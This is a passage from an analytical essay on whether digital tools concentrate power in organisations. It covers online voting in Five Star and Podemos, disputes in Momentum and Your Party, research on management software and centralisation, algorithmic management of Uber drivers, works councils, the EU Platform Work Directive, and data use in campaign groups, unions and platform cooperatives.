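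On 1 June the data protection authority ordered the association to hand over the list within five days. It held that the data belonged under the control of the movement, and that the association had only been processing it on the movement's behalf. The association gave up the list, and in August the members approved Conte on a different company's platform. Piva (2021), in *Forze politiche e garanzie giuridiche*, discusses the authority's ruling, the constitutional role of parties and how the law should regulate them.

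The ruling settled which organisation controlled the list. From June, Casaleggio could no longer stop the leaders from reaching the members, but ordinary members, including any who opposed Conte, still had no way to write to one another.

### How often the leaders lost

A vote restrains leaders only if they sometimes lose it. In *Are digital parties more democratic than traditional parties?*, Gerbaudo (2019) compared online votes in the Five Star Movement and Podemos, a left-wing Spanish party that the political scientist Pablo Iglesias and his colleagues founded in 2014. Podemos had its own platform, Participa. Gerbaudo used the parties' published results and rules, and interviewed six people who had built or worked with the platforms.

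Five Star had held more than 40 online referendums, and its leaders had lost two, both in early 2014. Members voted by 63% to stop treating illegal immigration as a crime, and by 50.5% to send a delegation to meet Matteo Renzi, who was forming a government. Grillo and Casaleggio reacted angrily on Grillo's blog. Podemos had held nine referendums, and its leaders had won them all.

Turnout was low, and in Five Star it fell from an average of 33% in 2013 and 2014 to 14% in 2017. In May 2017, when Podemos asked its members whether to call a vote of no confidence in the conservative government, under a fifth of the 487,160 people on its register took part, and 97% of voters said yes. Joining Podemos online was free, so the register must have included many people who had signed up once and forgotten about it, which makes the turnout percentages hard to interpret. When it needed a quorum, Podemos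 later began to count only members who had been active in the past year, which raised the percentage without adding voters.

Gerbaudo calls this "reactive democracy", because members mostly responded to proposals the leaders had already prepared, much as people click "like" on a post. The leaders chose the date, often at short notice, and the wording, a power Michels had noticed. Members of Podemos could in theory start a referendum themselves, but only if 10% of members or 20% of local groups backed it within three months. With 487,160 members, the first route required almost 49,000 supporters, more than half as many people as had voted on the no-confidence motion. Nobody managed to start one in over four years. Yago Bermejo, who helped set up the system, told Gerbaudo that the leaders had set the threshold too high because they feared losing control.

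The leaders' two defeats in more than 40 votes do not show how often members disagreed with them. Leaders who choose the questions can avoid the ones they expect to lose. Members may also have agreed with their leaders, as the Five Star politician Davide Bono told Gerbaudo. Hardly anyone in Podemos, for example, wanted to keep the conservatives in power. Members who disagreed could leave or stop voting, which would produce both the large majorities and the falling turnout.

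Some evidence is harder to explain by agreement between members and leaders. In 2017 Marika Cassimatis won the online vote to be Five Star's candidate for mayor of Genoa, and Grillo, the party's founder, cancelled her victory. His power to overrule the members' choice is what the definition of oligarchy requires. After the 2018 election, it emerged that someone had rewritten parts of the election programme members had approved online, to tone down its most radical policies.

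Members had a real choice mainly when the leaders were divided. Before Podemos's 2017 congress, Iglesias's proposal won 41.57% of the vote and that of his deputy, Iñigo Errejón, won 39.12%. The highest turnout came in 2018, when Iglesias and his partner, Irene Montero, asked members whether they should stay in their posts after heavy newspaper coverage of the 600,000-euro house they had bought. Of 188,176 voters, 68% said yes. Critics saw a leader using a plebiscite to silence an argument, as Lassalle had done by threatening to resign. But leaders can lose such a vote, and almost a third of voters chose to remove the couple.

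In late 2024 Five Star's members voted to abolish the post of guarantor, which Grillo held without a time limit and which let him supervise the movement's rules. He used his right to demand a second vote and lost it by a wider margin. Conte, the party's president, opposed him, so this was partly a victory of one leader over another. But members also removed a founder from a lifelong office by online ballot, which Michels would not have expected.

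Gerbaudo recommends that an independent committee should run the platforms, much as the car workers' monitor ran their referendum in 2021.

### Momentum's constitution by email

Momentum grew out of Jeremy Corbyn's successful 2015 campaign to lead Britain's Labour Party. The campaign had collected the details of a great many supporters, and Jon Lansman, one of Momentum's founders, controlled the company that held this data.

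By late 2016 Momentum had about 20,000 members and was split over how to decide policy. One camp wanted local groups to send delegates to a conference, as the German Social Democrats had done. The other, which included Lansman, wanted members to vote online. The supporters of delegates narrowly won a vote on the national committee. In December an email with a message from Corbyn asked all members to fill in a survey. About 40% replied, and about four-fifths of those preferred one member, one vote.

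On 10 January 2017 Lansman emailed a new constitution to the smaller steering committee, where his side had a majority. The committee approved it by email that evening. The constitution abolished the national committee, the steering committee itself and the body that had been preparing the conference. Members who accepted it only had to keep paying their subscriptions, and those who objected could cancel their membership.

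Lansman's supporters had a decent case, since delegates at local meetings are often the people with the most free evenings, and members had clearly said in the survey that they wanted a vote of their own. If most members were content with the outcome, Momentum was not an oligarchy by the definition used here. But members had been surveyed about a general principle, and Momentum adopted one member, one vote without putting the constitution to a members' vote.

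The national committee had the formal authority, but Lansman could bypass it and survey 20,000 people because his side had the list. Whoever sends the emails can also see who opens them and so get some idea of what members want. The committee could not bypass him in the same way, since its members had only their own contacts and whatever the newspapers would print.

### Your Party and its two portals

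Corbyn was on the other side of such a dispute eight years later. In July 2025 he and Zarah Sultana, an MP who had just left Labour, announced a new left-wing party with the working name Your Party. Hundreds of thousands of people signed up for updates. At that stage the party had no members, rules or elected officers, and little more than a mailing list and two well-known politicians.

On 18 September people on the list received an email inviting them to become paying members through a new website that Sultana had launched. Within hours Corbyn and four other members of parliament called the email unauthorised and told people to cancel any payments they had set up. Sultana said that more than 20,000 people had already joined and that a "sexist boys' club" had shut her out. Corbyn's side opened a second membership portal a few days later. The data and money from the first had gone to a separate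 company, and the two camps argued for weeks about transferring them to the party.

In an established party, the members can in principle settle a quarrel between leaders. Your Party's leaders, however, quarrelled before its first conference about who would register the members, and therefore who would be able to call them to a vote. Control of the mailing list gave power, as it had in Freeman's women's groups.

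Your Party's founding conference in November 2025 gave some control to members, who narrowly chose collective leadership over a single leader. But conflict continued, and the entire Scottish leadership committee resigned the following April. By July the New Statesman had published Kenyon (2026), *Your Party, an autopsy*, on why the party had imploded.

A year after the conference, the leaders asked members to reverse its decision. Jarvis (2026), in *Your Party set to change its name and abolish collective leadership*, reports that the officers of the party's executive committee and Corbyn, now its parliamentary leader, drafted a package of changes. Under these proposals, the party would be called The Alternative, have a single leader, and hold a conference in May 2027 to decide its policies, which it has not had until now.

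Asking members again is not undemocratic in itself. They may have changed their minds after an unhappy year, and a policy conference would give them more say. But the officers both wrote the proposals and argued for them on the party's website. According to the website, "few would disagree" that collective leadership has so far not worked as hoped. Several of those now proposing to replace the system had been responsible for making it work, and the statement leaves open whether the fault lay with the system or with the people running it.

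Members of Your Party have until 14 December to vote on the package. If they accept it, they will elect their first single leader in autumn 2027. Democratic Bloc, a faction that wants members to run the party, says the vote is unconstitutional and has told its supporters not to take part. A boycott makes it easier for the package to pass, and the result won't show which non-voters objected and which forgot. The New World's diary column *Jeremy Corbyn's Your Party to be renamed... The Alternative* (2 December 2026) already treated the new name as settled in its headline.

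## Whether management data moves decisions up or down in companies

Companies are a good place to test one part of Michels' argument, that control of the records brings control of the decisions. Companies have kept records on computers since the 1950s, and researchers can compare thousands of companies before and after they adopt a new tool. Political parties offer less evidence, because few run on software and most of those that do are less than twenty years old.

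### Shareholders as a rank and file

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described American companies whose shares had spread among so many people that no owner could restrain the managers. Tolbert and Hiatt compare these shareholders to Michels' rank and file. The shareholders elect the board of directors, but usually by approving the existing board's list of candidates, and the managers originally chose that board.

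Managers also hold most of the powers over information. They keep the accounts, and Berle and Means pointed out that they could publish misleading ones. Shareholders had trouble reaching one another. According to Tolbert and Hiatt, until 1992 shareholders who contacted more than ten others about a vote counted as an interest group under American rules. If the group owned over 5% of the stock, it needed the regulator's approval before it sent anything. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, fought changes to these rules. The 1992 change helped set off a wave of activism among big investors, so the power to address the members seems to matter in a company much as it does in a party.

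Companies have tried to align managers' interests with the owners' by paying managers partly in shares. But a manager with inside knowledge can sell before the other owners learn of it. Joseph Nacchio, the head of the telephone company Qwest, sold $100.8 million of its shares in 2001 while he knew its finances were getting worse.

Most management software records the work of employees, and the comparison does not hold for them because they usually do not elect their managers. Exceptions include the members of Mondragon's cooperatives, and in Germany the employees of the largest companies elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the top managers. But in most companies employees have no right to get their way even if they all agree, so a head office that takes decisions away from its factories is not an oligarchy by the definition used here.

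Tolbert and Hiatt suggest treating oligarchy as a matter of degree, with three components: how concentrated decisions are at the top, how long leaders stay, and how insulated they are from control. Studies of management software mostly measure the first, centralisation. They are still useful for understanding unions, because a large union has layers similar to a company's. If software lets a head office manage without a plant manager's local knowledge, it may also let a national union manage without its branch secretaries.

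### Two old predictions

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published a forecast in the Harvard Business Review called *Management in the 1980's*. They thought that companies had decentralised largely because they had become too complicated for a few people at the top to follow, and that computers would remove this obstacle. Top managers would take back the planning, programs would take over much of middle managers' work, and many middle managers would lose status and pay. The organisation chart, then roughly a pyramid, would look like a football balanced on a church bell.

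Thirty years later, Shoshana Zuboff described a different possibility in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). She had studied paper mills where operators who used to judge pulp by its feel and smell now sat in control rooms and read figures from a screen. The computers that automated their work also produced a detailed record of it, an effect she called "informating". Operators who could see and interpret the record could learn how the whole mill worked and make decisions that had belonged to managers. But managers could also use the record to watch the operators, and many managers were reluctant to share it because their authority depended on knowing more than the operators.

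Leavitt and Whisler made a definite forecast but got the date wrong, since American companies still had plenty of middle managers in the 1980s. Zuboff's view is harder to refute because it allows either outcome, depending on what managers do with the data. We need larger samples to find out which outcome is more common.

### Looking it up or asking the boss

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) argues that "information and communication technology" is really two technologies with opposite effects on where decisions are made. Communication technology moves them up. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant country could make decisions about war and peace because he had no quick way to ask for instructions. Today he can ask at any moment, and he decides very little. Information technology moves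 decisions down, as when nurses diagnose complaints that once required a doctor.

Their model treats a hierarchy as a way to reduce how much people have to learn. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rare ones to a manager. Suppose a workshop has 100 machine faults a month: 50 jams, 30 worn belts, 15 sensor errors and 5 electrical faults. Keeping the workers trained in each kind of fault takes ten hours a month, and each question takes half an hour of the manager's time. Training in jams saves the manager 25 hours and training in belts saves 15, so both are worthwhile. Training in sensor errors would save only seven and a half hours, so the workers ask the manager about those.

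| Situation | Training in one kind of fault | One question to the manager | Faults the workers handle | Faults the manager handles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 hours | 30 minutes | 80 | 20 |
| Phones make questions quicker | 10 hours | 15 minutes | 50 | 50 |
| A searchable manual makes learning quicker | 5 hours | 30 minutes | 95 | 5 |

Decisions move up to managers when they can answer questions faster, and down to workers when learning costs less. In the general version of the model, problems are ordered from most to least common, and workers learn to solve them up to a point *z*. The best *z* satisfies *a* = *h* × *f*(*z*) × *m*, where *a* is the cost of learning one more problem, *h* is the time a manager needs to answer a question, *f*(*z*) is how often the last problem learned comes up, and *m* is the cost of the manager's time. If *h* falls, *f*(*z*) must rise to keep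 the two sides equal, which means workers stop learning at a more common problem and refer more problems to managers.

Bloom and colleagues tested this on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who really made the decisions on hiring, new products and sales. The researchers combined the answers with records of each firm's software. They used enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which brings a company's data on orders, stocks, machine failures and finances into one system, as a measure of easy access to information. They used intranets as a measure of easy communication, and measured these by the private data lines connecting a company's sites.

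Plant managers with ERP had 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy, enough to move an average manager from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Those with intranets had 0.19 standard deviations less, which would move an average manager down to about the 43rd. In a company that adopted both, the two effects would almost cancel out, which may be why the number of computers per worker had no clear effect on autonomy.

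The evidence is weaker for ordinary workers. Software that helps them design and make parts was associated with more say over their own pace and tasks, as the model predicts. Intranets were associated with less say, but that estimate was not statistically significant. Workers mostly set their own pace in only 11% of cases and mostly decided who did which task in only 12%.

These are correlations, and a company that trusts its plant managers may simply be more willing to buy them good software. Bloom and colleagues tried to address this by using firms' distance from Walldorf, Germany, where the leading ERP company, SAP, is based. European firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to use SAP's software, and their plant managers had more autonomy. But the effect of SAP's software estimated this way is about nine times as large as the simple correlation for ERP, and so imprecise that it is barely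 distinguishable from zero. The estimate supports the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size.

The model also leaves out most of what worried Michels. It assumes that everyone wants the same thing and that workers ask the manager only because asking is easier than learning, so it doesn't cover a union secretary who keeps the membership figures to himself.

### Forecasts that headquarters can read

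Predictive analytics is software that uses past records to forecast things like demand, staffing needs or defects. Labro, Lang and Omartian (2023), in *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority*, studied its use in more than 25,000 American factories, using confidential census data for 2010 and 2015. Managers of factories that used it more had less authority over matters such as hiring, pay, prices, new products and investment. Headquarters also had more control over which data these factories gathered, and the factories spent less on managers' pay.

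According to the Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, Eva Labro thinks the data replaced knowledge that only plant managers used to have. A manager in Ohio might know that local farmers order more pumps after a wet spring. Once a forecasting program has ten years of order and rainfall data, someone in Chicago can set the production schedule without phoning the manager.

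This complicates Michels' idea of indispensability, which held that special knowledge makes officials hard to replace. Here software made local officials easier to replace, but higher officials gained. A union that adopted similar tools might end the control of a branch secretary who has run the local for thirty years, but leave its members facing a stronger national office.

The factories' ordinary workers did not gain much either. Their total number hardly changed, but more of them were part-time or temporary and worked irregular hours. Companies tied bonuses, promotions and dismissals more closely to measured performance. *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, an earlier version of the research, adds that more employees knew the numerical targets. Headquarters, however, had decided what to measure. The earlier version also reports that the results held up in a test based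 on increased government demand for data. This makes it less likely that the whole pattern arose because head offices that favoured tight control also favoured software.

ERP and predictive analytics draw on much the same records, yet ERP was associated with more authority for plant managers and predictive analytics with less. The workshop example can explain this difference by where the information ends up. An ERP screen in the factory helps the plant manager solve a problem on the spot. A forecast on a screen at headquarters works like a report from below that takes very little effort, since the plant manager doesn't have to write it.

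An older theory, from the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, fits the second case even better. Companies delegate because people lower down know more, and in return accept that those people will partly pursue their own aims. When headquarters can see more, it has less reason to accept this. The theory is closer to Michels because it assumes that leaders and subordinates want different things. Its weakness is that plant managers with ERP had more autonomy in Bloom and colleagues' sample, although ERP also gives headquarters a better view.

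Swiss companies provide a counterexample to the American factories. In *HR analytics*, Lehmann (2026) studied software that analyses employee data, for instance to forecast staffing needs or find out why people resign. Decisions were more decentralised in organisations that used it. Lehmann's German summary, *HR-Analytics* (2026), gives the sample as just under 500 companies. In those using the software, strategic decisions had moved from top managers to middle managers, and people with no managerial role made more of the operational decisions. The difference was mainly in planning work, defining tasks and investing.

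Lehmann adjusted for company size, strategy, culture and many other factors, but the survey cannot rule out that companies which already trusted their staff adopted the software sooner. The survey also relied on companies' descriptions of themselves, and a personnel director may see delegation where the staff do not. Still, the other studies are consistent with Lehmann's advice that managers who want to strengthen their employees should share the data with them quickly and fully, and use tools that support decisions without automating them.

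### What fewer managers means

Monitoring software and collaboration software can both reduce the number of managers, so that number is a poor guide to who decides. In *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations*, Gulati, Puranam and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. Suppose five supervisors each watch ten people. If monitoring software lets each supervisor watch twenty-five, the company needs only two supervisors, and the workers are no freer than before. If a shared task board lets the workers settle 60% of their problems among themselves, the company also needs only two supervisors, but the workers make more of the decisions.

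Gulati and colleagues expected collaborative software to work in the second way. They looked at tools such as Jira and Smartsheet, which let a team see who is doing what, divide up tasks and edit shared plans. Their data covered 3,017 listed American companies from 2010 to 2019. They counted a company as an adopter once its job advertisements asked for experience with one of three such tools. The number of adopters rose from 106 in 2010 to 1,251 by 2019.

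The main test matched 622 adopters with 941 similar companies that never adopted, and compared how the two groups changed from up to four years before adoption to up to four years after. Managers' share of employees fell by 0.8 percentage points at the adopters relative to the other companies. The average share was about 25%, so this is a fall of 3.2%. A company with 10,000 employees, 2,520 of them managers, would have about 80 fewer managers.

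Relative to the other companies, adopters ended up on average with about 4% more managers and about 20% more of everyone else. More managers left after adoption, but managers' share of the workforce fell mainly because the companies grew without hiring managers at the same rate. The main estimate allows for company size, but the software was not assigned at random, and fast-growing companies may have been more likely to buy it.

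To see whether decisions had moved down, Gulati and colleagues counted words in job advertisements for non-managers. Words about deciding independently rose by 5.2%, and words about working with colleagues by 7.2%. That is one extra word about independence in roughly every nine advertisements, and one extra word about collaboration in every thirty-three. Companies can advertise for people who "take ownership" without letting them make decisions. The researchers got similar results with other sources, including the employee review site Glassdoor, but giving employees a vote on whether to buy new machines would be far better evidence than the wording of job descriptions.

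The results also differed by industry. In services, the number of words about independence rose by about one for every four advertisements. In manufacturing it hardly changed, although the share of managers fell slightly. Labro and colleagues studied factories, so their results conflict with these less than they first appear to. A software team can often resolve a clash over deadlines by looking at a shared board, while a shift on an assembly line has far fewer such clashes to resolve.

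Some companies have recently cut layers of management. In September 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told each of its organisations to raise the number of employees per manager by at least 15% within about six months. He complained of too many meetings and too many people having to approve decisions, and wanted staff to decide more for themselves. In its warehouses, however, Amazon has used scanners to measure how fast each worker handles goods and how long they pause. A supervisor there can keep track of more people because the workers have so little discretion. The same ratio of staff to managers could therefore go with wide discretion in Amazon's offices and very little in its warehouses.

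### When the app gives the instructions

Algorithmic management means using software to assign, monitor, rate or reward work. Uber took it further than most companies, because its drivers might never meet a manager. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016) describes how this worked. Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark wrote it after following drivers' online forums for nine months and interviewing some drivers.

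Uber called its drivers independent but withheld much of the information they would have needed to run a business. A driver had a few seconds to accept a trip, without seeing the destination or the fare. He could lose access to the app if he refused too many trips or got low ratings from passengers. A map showed him where prices were high, but they might have dropped by the time he got there.

Uber therefore held all four powers over information. It collected the data and saw all of it, while each driver saw only his own small part. It could message every driver, but they could not message one another through the app. It also worded the question put to drivers, which was always whether to take this trip, and left out the facts they needed to decide sensibly.

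Hiding destinations from drivers can protect passengers, because drivers who know where a trip ends may refuse short trips or avoid poor neighbourhoods. But it also let Uber fill unprofitable trips at the drivers' expense, and the drivers had no say in how to balance passengers' interests against their own. Drivers in a platform cooperative, where the workers own the app, could at least vote on this.

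Rosenblat and Stark probably heard more from dissatisfied drivers than from contented ones, since people with complaints have more reason to post on a forum. In 2022 Uber began to show many American drivers the destination and their expected pay before they accepted a trip, which shows that the technology never required the secrecy. Drivers also used the forums to compare fares and work out how the system behaved, much as the longshore workers compared notes in their hiring hall.

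Ordinary employers now use similar tools. In a 2025 OECD survey of more than 6,000 companies in six countries, 90% of American companies used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The share averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan. These figures include a lot of ordinary software, such as programs that record working hours, so they do not show that 90% of American companies manage workers the way Uber does.

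Most managers the OECD surveyed thought the tools improved their decisions. Many also worried that it was unclear who was responsible for a tool's mistakes, or that they could not follow its logic. A supervisor who has to defend a rating he cannot explain has lost some authority to headquarters or to the company that sold the software. The survey did not cover workers, who might have described the benefits differently.

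### What German works councils can block

German employees have a stronger position than Uber's drivers because they can elect a works council to represent them at their workplace. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021, councils that have to assess an AI system have also been able to call in an outside expert more easily, at the employer's expense.

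*Between Control and Participation*, by Martin Krzywdzinski and colleagues, is a case study of one German company's algorithmic management system. Workers influenced the system because management needed their knowledge of how the work was really done, and because the works council could use its legal rights to bargain over the design.

The council's right to refuse is probably a more lasting source of influence than the workers' knowledge. Workers are indispensable while the designers are still learning from them, but once their knowledge is in the software, the company may need them less. This seems to have happened to Labro's plant managers. The right to refuse remains after the system is running, and it applies again when the employer wants to change how the system monitors people.

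One case cannot show how often councils succeed, and although most large German workplaces have a council, most workplaces do not. A works council is also a small body of delegates, and in workplaces with at least 200 employees, at least one member can do council work full time. Over the years, these members learn more about the software than their colleagues do, and Michels argued that this kind of expertise gives leaders power over the people they represent. But employees elect the council by secret ballot every four years, so they can vote out a representative who has become too friendly with management, although they cannot vote out the managers.

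### What platforms have to tell their workers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 applies to companies like Uber that organise work through an app. It covers both employees and the self-employed, and most of its rules on algorithms concern access to information. A platform must tell its workers and their representatives:

- what it monitors, why, and who receives the data;
- which kinds of decision its software makes or supports;
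- the main factors in those decisions and their relative importance;
- the grounds for suspending an account or refusing to pay.

The workers must get this in writing by their first working day, and again before any change that affects their working conditions. Only a person, not a program, may decide to suspend or close an account. The directive also bans some kinds of data collection outright. For example, a platform may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or try to predict whether someone will join a union.

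One of the less noticed rules requires platforms to give their workers a private way to contact one another, and bars the platforms from reading the messages. Uber's drivers had to set this up themselves on outside forums, which reached only the drivers who happened to find them. A private channel to every driver in a city would make it much easier to organise a strike, or to find out that everyone's pay fell in the same week.

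The directive gives workers less influence over the content of the rules. A driver can learn that his acceptance rate counts for more than his passengers' ratings, but he can't change that weighting. Representatives of employed platform workers have a right to be consulted when a platform introduces new systems or makes substantial changes, and larger platforms have to pay for an expert to help them. This right is weaker than the German right to withhold agreement.

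Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until they did, drivers generally could not enforce it directly against a private company. Some countries already had laws covering part of what it requires. Since 2021 all Spanish companies, not just platforms, have had to tell their works councils about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. Italy introduced a broad duty to inform workers about automated systems in 2022, but a year later limited it to fully automated systems. An Italian employer outside the platform economy may therefore be able to avoid the duty by having a supervisor approve whatever the software recommends.

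## Member data in unions, campaign groups and platform cooperatives

Unions, campaign groups and cooperatives claim to act for their members, whereas Uber's drivers never chose the people who designed their app. Many of these organisations now use software to record what their members do. Campaign groups rely on such records most, so they are a good case for examining whether being measured gives members any influence.

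### How a campaign group tests its messages

A group with a million email addresses can find out in an afternoon which of several campaigns its supporters like, using a method marketers call A/B testing. Staff write an email for each campaign and send it to a random sample. Software counts how many people open it, sign the petition, give money or leave the list, and staff then send the most successful email to everyone else. The political communication scholar David Karpf told Journalist's Resource in a *Research chat* (2012) that the American progressive group MoveOn was by then doing this every day.

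Suppose the staff draft three campaigns and email each one to 10,000 supporters.

| Campaign | Opened | Signed | Gave money | Amount raised | Left the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River pollution | 2,400 | 900 | 30 | £300 | 20 |
| Hospital parking charges | 2,100 | 700 | 60 | £900 | 25 |
| Library closures | 1,700 | 650 | 40 | £480 | 8 |

The email about rivers got the most signatures, the one about parking raised the most money, and the one about libraries drove away the fewest people. Staff have to decide which of these counts as success, and how they write the emails can also affect the results. About 38% of people who opened either the rivers or the libraries email signed, so a better subject line for libraries might have closed the gap in signatures.

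The difference between 900 and 700 signatures is too large to be luck, so the staff have a reliable answer to the question they asked. But nobody could choose a campaign about rents, because nobody had drafted one. And 7,600 of the 10,000 people in the river sample never opened the email, perhaps because they disagreed with it or were on holiday.

Staff do not always follow the data on readers' responses. An employee of the liberal American website Daily Kos (2016) described letting petitions compete for readers' attention while also considering which ones the staff needed to prioritise.

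### Influence without a vote

Karpf argues that such testing gives supporters real influence, and calls it "passive democratic feedback", an idea he developed in his book *Analytic Activism* (2016). In *The reason why your inbox is flooded with political e-mail*, Karpf (2014) explains that staff learn something about what supporters want from every unopened email and every departure from the list, and that quick weekly surveys can add to this. He sees counting clicks as an improvement on the approach of groups that recruited by post from the 1970s, whose members sent a cheque and had little to do with their daily work.

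The British group 38 Degrees fits his account well. In *Organising today*, a staff member told Mahony that if an email gets poor open and click rates, "we just drop it", and she agreed that a strong response gives the staff a mandate. Supporters can also prompt campaigns. In *How we choose campaigns*, Carroll (2015) traces the group's campaign against selling off England's public forests to a supporter's Facebook post. Staff polled the members the next Monday and then launched a petition, which more than half a million people eventually signed. The minister dropped the plan within weeks.

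MoveOn went further in 2013, when President Obama proposed missile strikes on Syria. Karpf (2013) reports in *MoveOn.org and military action in Syria* that the staff sent members a video debate among five experts, surveyed a random sample and then called a vote of the whole membership. Over 100,000 people voted within a day, and 73% wanted MoveOn to oppose the strikes. MoveOn had more than eight million members, so turnout was a little over 1%. The writer Micah Sifry objected that groups like MoveOn were using snap surveys to cover up divisions among their members, on a question too difficult for A/B testing. The expert debate partly answers his objection, and the random survey could have shown whether the voters were typical, but one day gave members very little time to change their minds.

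Supporters gain less than Karpf suggests when judged by the four powers over information. Staff collect the records, often from people who do not know they are members. When Karpf asked audiences who was on MoveOn's list, some people raised their hands, but most lowered them when he asked who was a member. Staff also see the records. In an extract from his book, Karpf (2017) describes internal dashboards that professional campaigners read and discuss at weekly meetings. Staff can also write to everyone, while supporters mostly cannot write to one another. Karpf notes that email connects members to the organisation but not to each other.

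Supporters have a larger share of the fourth power, wording the question. They can start their own petitions on both groups' websites, and 38 Degrees has at times asked everyone for campaign ideas. To keep their own biases out, staff and volunteers then used text-analysis software to draw up a shortlist of the most popular ideas for members to vote on. Somebody still has to decide whether, for example, "save our buses" and "cheaper trains" are one idea or two.

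Supporters mainly gain a veto. They can stop a campaign by ignoring it, but they cannot replace the staff that way. Still, they lose nothing by leaving, and a group that drops whatever its supporters ignore will find it hard to defy most of them for long. Such a group is therefore not clearly an oligarchy by the definition used here. Karpf worries more that groups will choose issues that attract clicks over issues that matter.

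### Members as an audience

Critics of this model think it turns members into an audience whose reactions staff study in order to persuade them. The most detailed evidence comes from Amber Macintyre's *Campaigning by Numbers* (2019). Macintyre had been Amnesty International's digital activism coordinator and later returned to observe its staff at work. She also studied Tactical Tech, a grant-funded group with no members.

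Amnesty staff used data mainly to raise money and win support for campaigns that they or a smaller group of members had already chosen. One campaigner had analysed what Twitter users thought about human rights in a particular country. When Macintyre asked whether the team would have changed its projects if the results had contradicted its views, the campaigner said no. In 2014, Amnesty also surveyed 25,000 people about its strategy. One employee said the results confirmed decisions the staff had already made, although the strong interest in women's rights surprised them and they gave the subject more weight.

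Amnesty also set a target of 25 million supporters. Several employees told Macintyre that politicians listen to large organisations, and one recalled that a national branch suddenly began getting meetings once its membership reached 100,000. Supporters can therefore add to the staff's authority just by being counted, whatever they think of the strategy.

Amnesty's members still set its broad strategy in regular meetings, where they can argue with one another, so this does not make the organisation undemocratic. Macintyre also sees advantages in leaving some decisions to experts. An organisation that defends prisoners should not abandon one because the email about him did badly. Her evidence does not contradict Karpf's main examples, since neither of her organisations works like MoveOn. But it does show that staff can use the same tools either to choose a campaign or to promote one, and an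 outsider who saw only the open rates could not tell which they were doing.

### Organising databases in unions

Union organisers have long kept lists of who supports the union in each workplace, and many of these lists are now databases. A typical record gives a worker's department and shift, notes from past conversations, and a rating from 1 (a strong supporter) to 5 (an opponent). Action Builder, which the non-profit Action Network developed with the American union federation AFL-CIO, is one tool for keeping these records. Administrators decide which organisers can open which records.

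A shared database makes organisers easier to replace. Headquarters can also use it to see which members other people listen to, and perhaps which of them dislike the leadership. An official could use ratings collected for a strike to decide which members to remind to vote in the union's own election.

American law gives challengers some protection. Since 1959 unions have had to distribute any candidate's campaign literature if the candidate pays for it. In workplaces where membership is compulsory, a candidate may also inspect the members' names and addresses once in the 30 days before the election. The law bars incumbents from campaigning with union resources, though the car workers' old leaders did so by email. The law gives challengers no right to see the ratings or to find out who opens the union's emails.

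There is very little published evidence on how unions use these databases. It is not known how often national offices refuse local branches access, or whether access affects who wins union elections.

### Central and local power in parties

Researchers know more about parties, although they have mostly studied data on voters, not members. Dommett (2025), in *The 'datafication' of campaigning in British party politics*, finds that central staff or hired consultants do most of the sophisticated analysis, which gives parties a reason to centralise their records. Labour's central staff used algorithms to decide which streets, and sometimes which people, to target. Dommett adds that a standard question about voting intention produces better data than a conversation about a voter's local worries. A party that wants good data may therefore give its activists less freedom on the doorstep. The more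 decentralised Greens have kept a local approach.

Kefford, Dommett, Baldwin-Philippi and colleagues (2022) pooled research from six countries in *Data-Driven Campaigning and Democratic Disruption* and found less central control than one might expect. Their best example is the German Social Democratic Party, which Michels studied. Its headquarters had no structure for imposing a data-driven strategy, and local activists often made decisions without any data. One local campaign strategist in Germany had to ask an interviewer what "predictive modelling" was. The data teams in the Social Democrats and Labour were also cut off from other teams. Outside the United States, even a major party's data team seldom had more than ten people at election time.

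Fees can also restrict access to data. In American primaries, campaigns have to pay their party to use its voter file, which gives the party some leverage over poorer challengers.

Kefford and colleagues had to combine interviews and documents from separate national studies, so their comparisons are rough. They were also studying election campaigns, and a branch can choose its own leaflets without a say over party policy.

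For *Data Driven-Campaign Infrastructures in Europe*, Barclay, Dommett and Russmann (2024) interviewed officials and campaigners from nine parties in Austria and Britain, all of which kept membership databases. A Liberal Democrat explained that nearly all of the party's money came from members, so it studied their habits to find more people like them. A former Conservative employee recalled that nobody in the target seats cared about membership records during an election. In these accounts, members appear mostly as donors and helpers. However, the interviewees were mostly the people who managed the data, and a branch secretary who could not get her own members' addresses might have described the system differently.

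Bohn, Gümüsay and colleagues (2023), in *Digital organising*, suggest a general rule: turning activity into data tends to centralise decision-making, while connecting people tends to disperse it. In the factories Bloom and colleagues studied, data dispersed decision-making and connections centralised it, but there the plant manager had the data on her screen and the private lines connected her to headquarters. In a party or campaign group, the data usually go to head office, and the connections that spread power are those among members. The effect seems to depend less on the type of software than on who can read the records and who can write to whom.

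### Cooperatives that run on an app

Members of a platform cooperative own the app that assigns their work, so they should be able to change its rules. For example, two couriers may be free when a meal is ready. Anna is two minutes away and has made five deliveries this evening, while Ben is six minutes away and has made one. The app could send Anna because she is nearest, so the food arrives hot, or Ben because he has made fewer deliveries, which evens out their earnings if they are paid by the delivery. Members can decide at a meeting which rule the app should follow, but only if they know that it follows one.

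CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle delivery cooperatives, grew out of the Nuit Debout protests in France. Christiaens explains that local cooperatives get its software free if they follow the federation's principles. The cooperatives set their own prices and pay, and typically a human dispatcher uses a map to assign orders to couriers. The dispatcher works alongside the couriers, so they can complain to someone they know. Any member may read the software's public source code, but few couriers are able to, and changing it usually means persuading a small team of developers.

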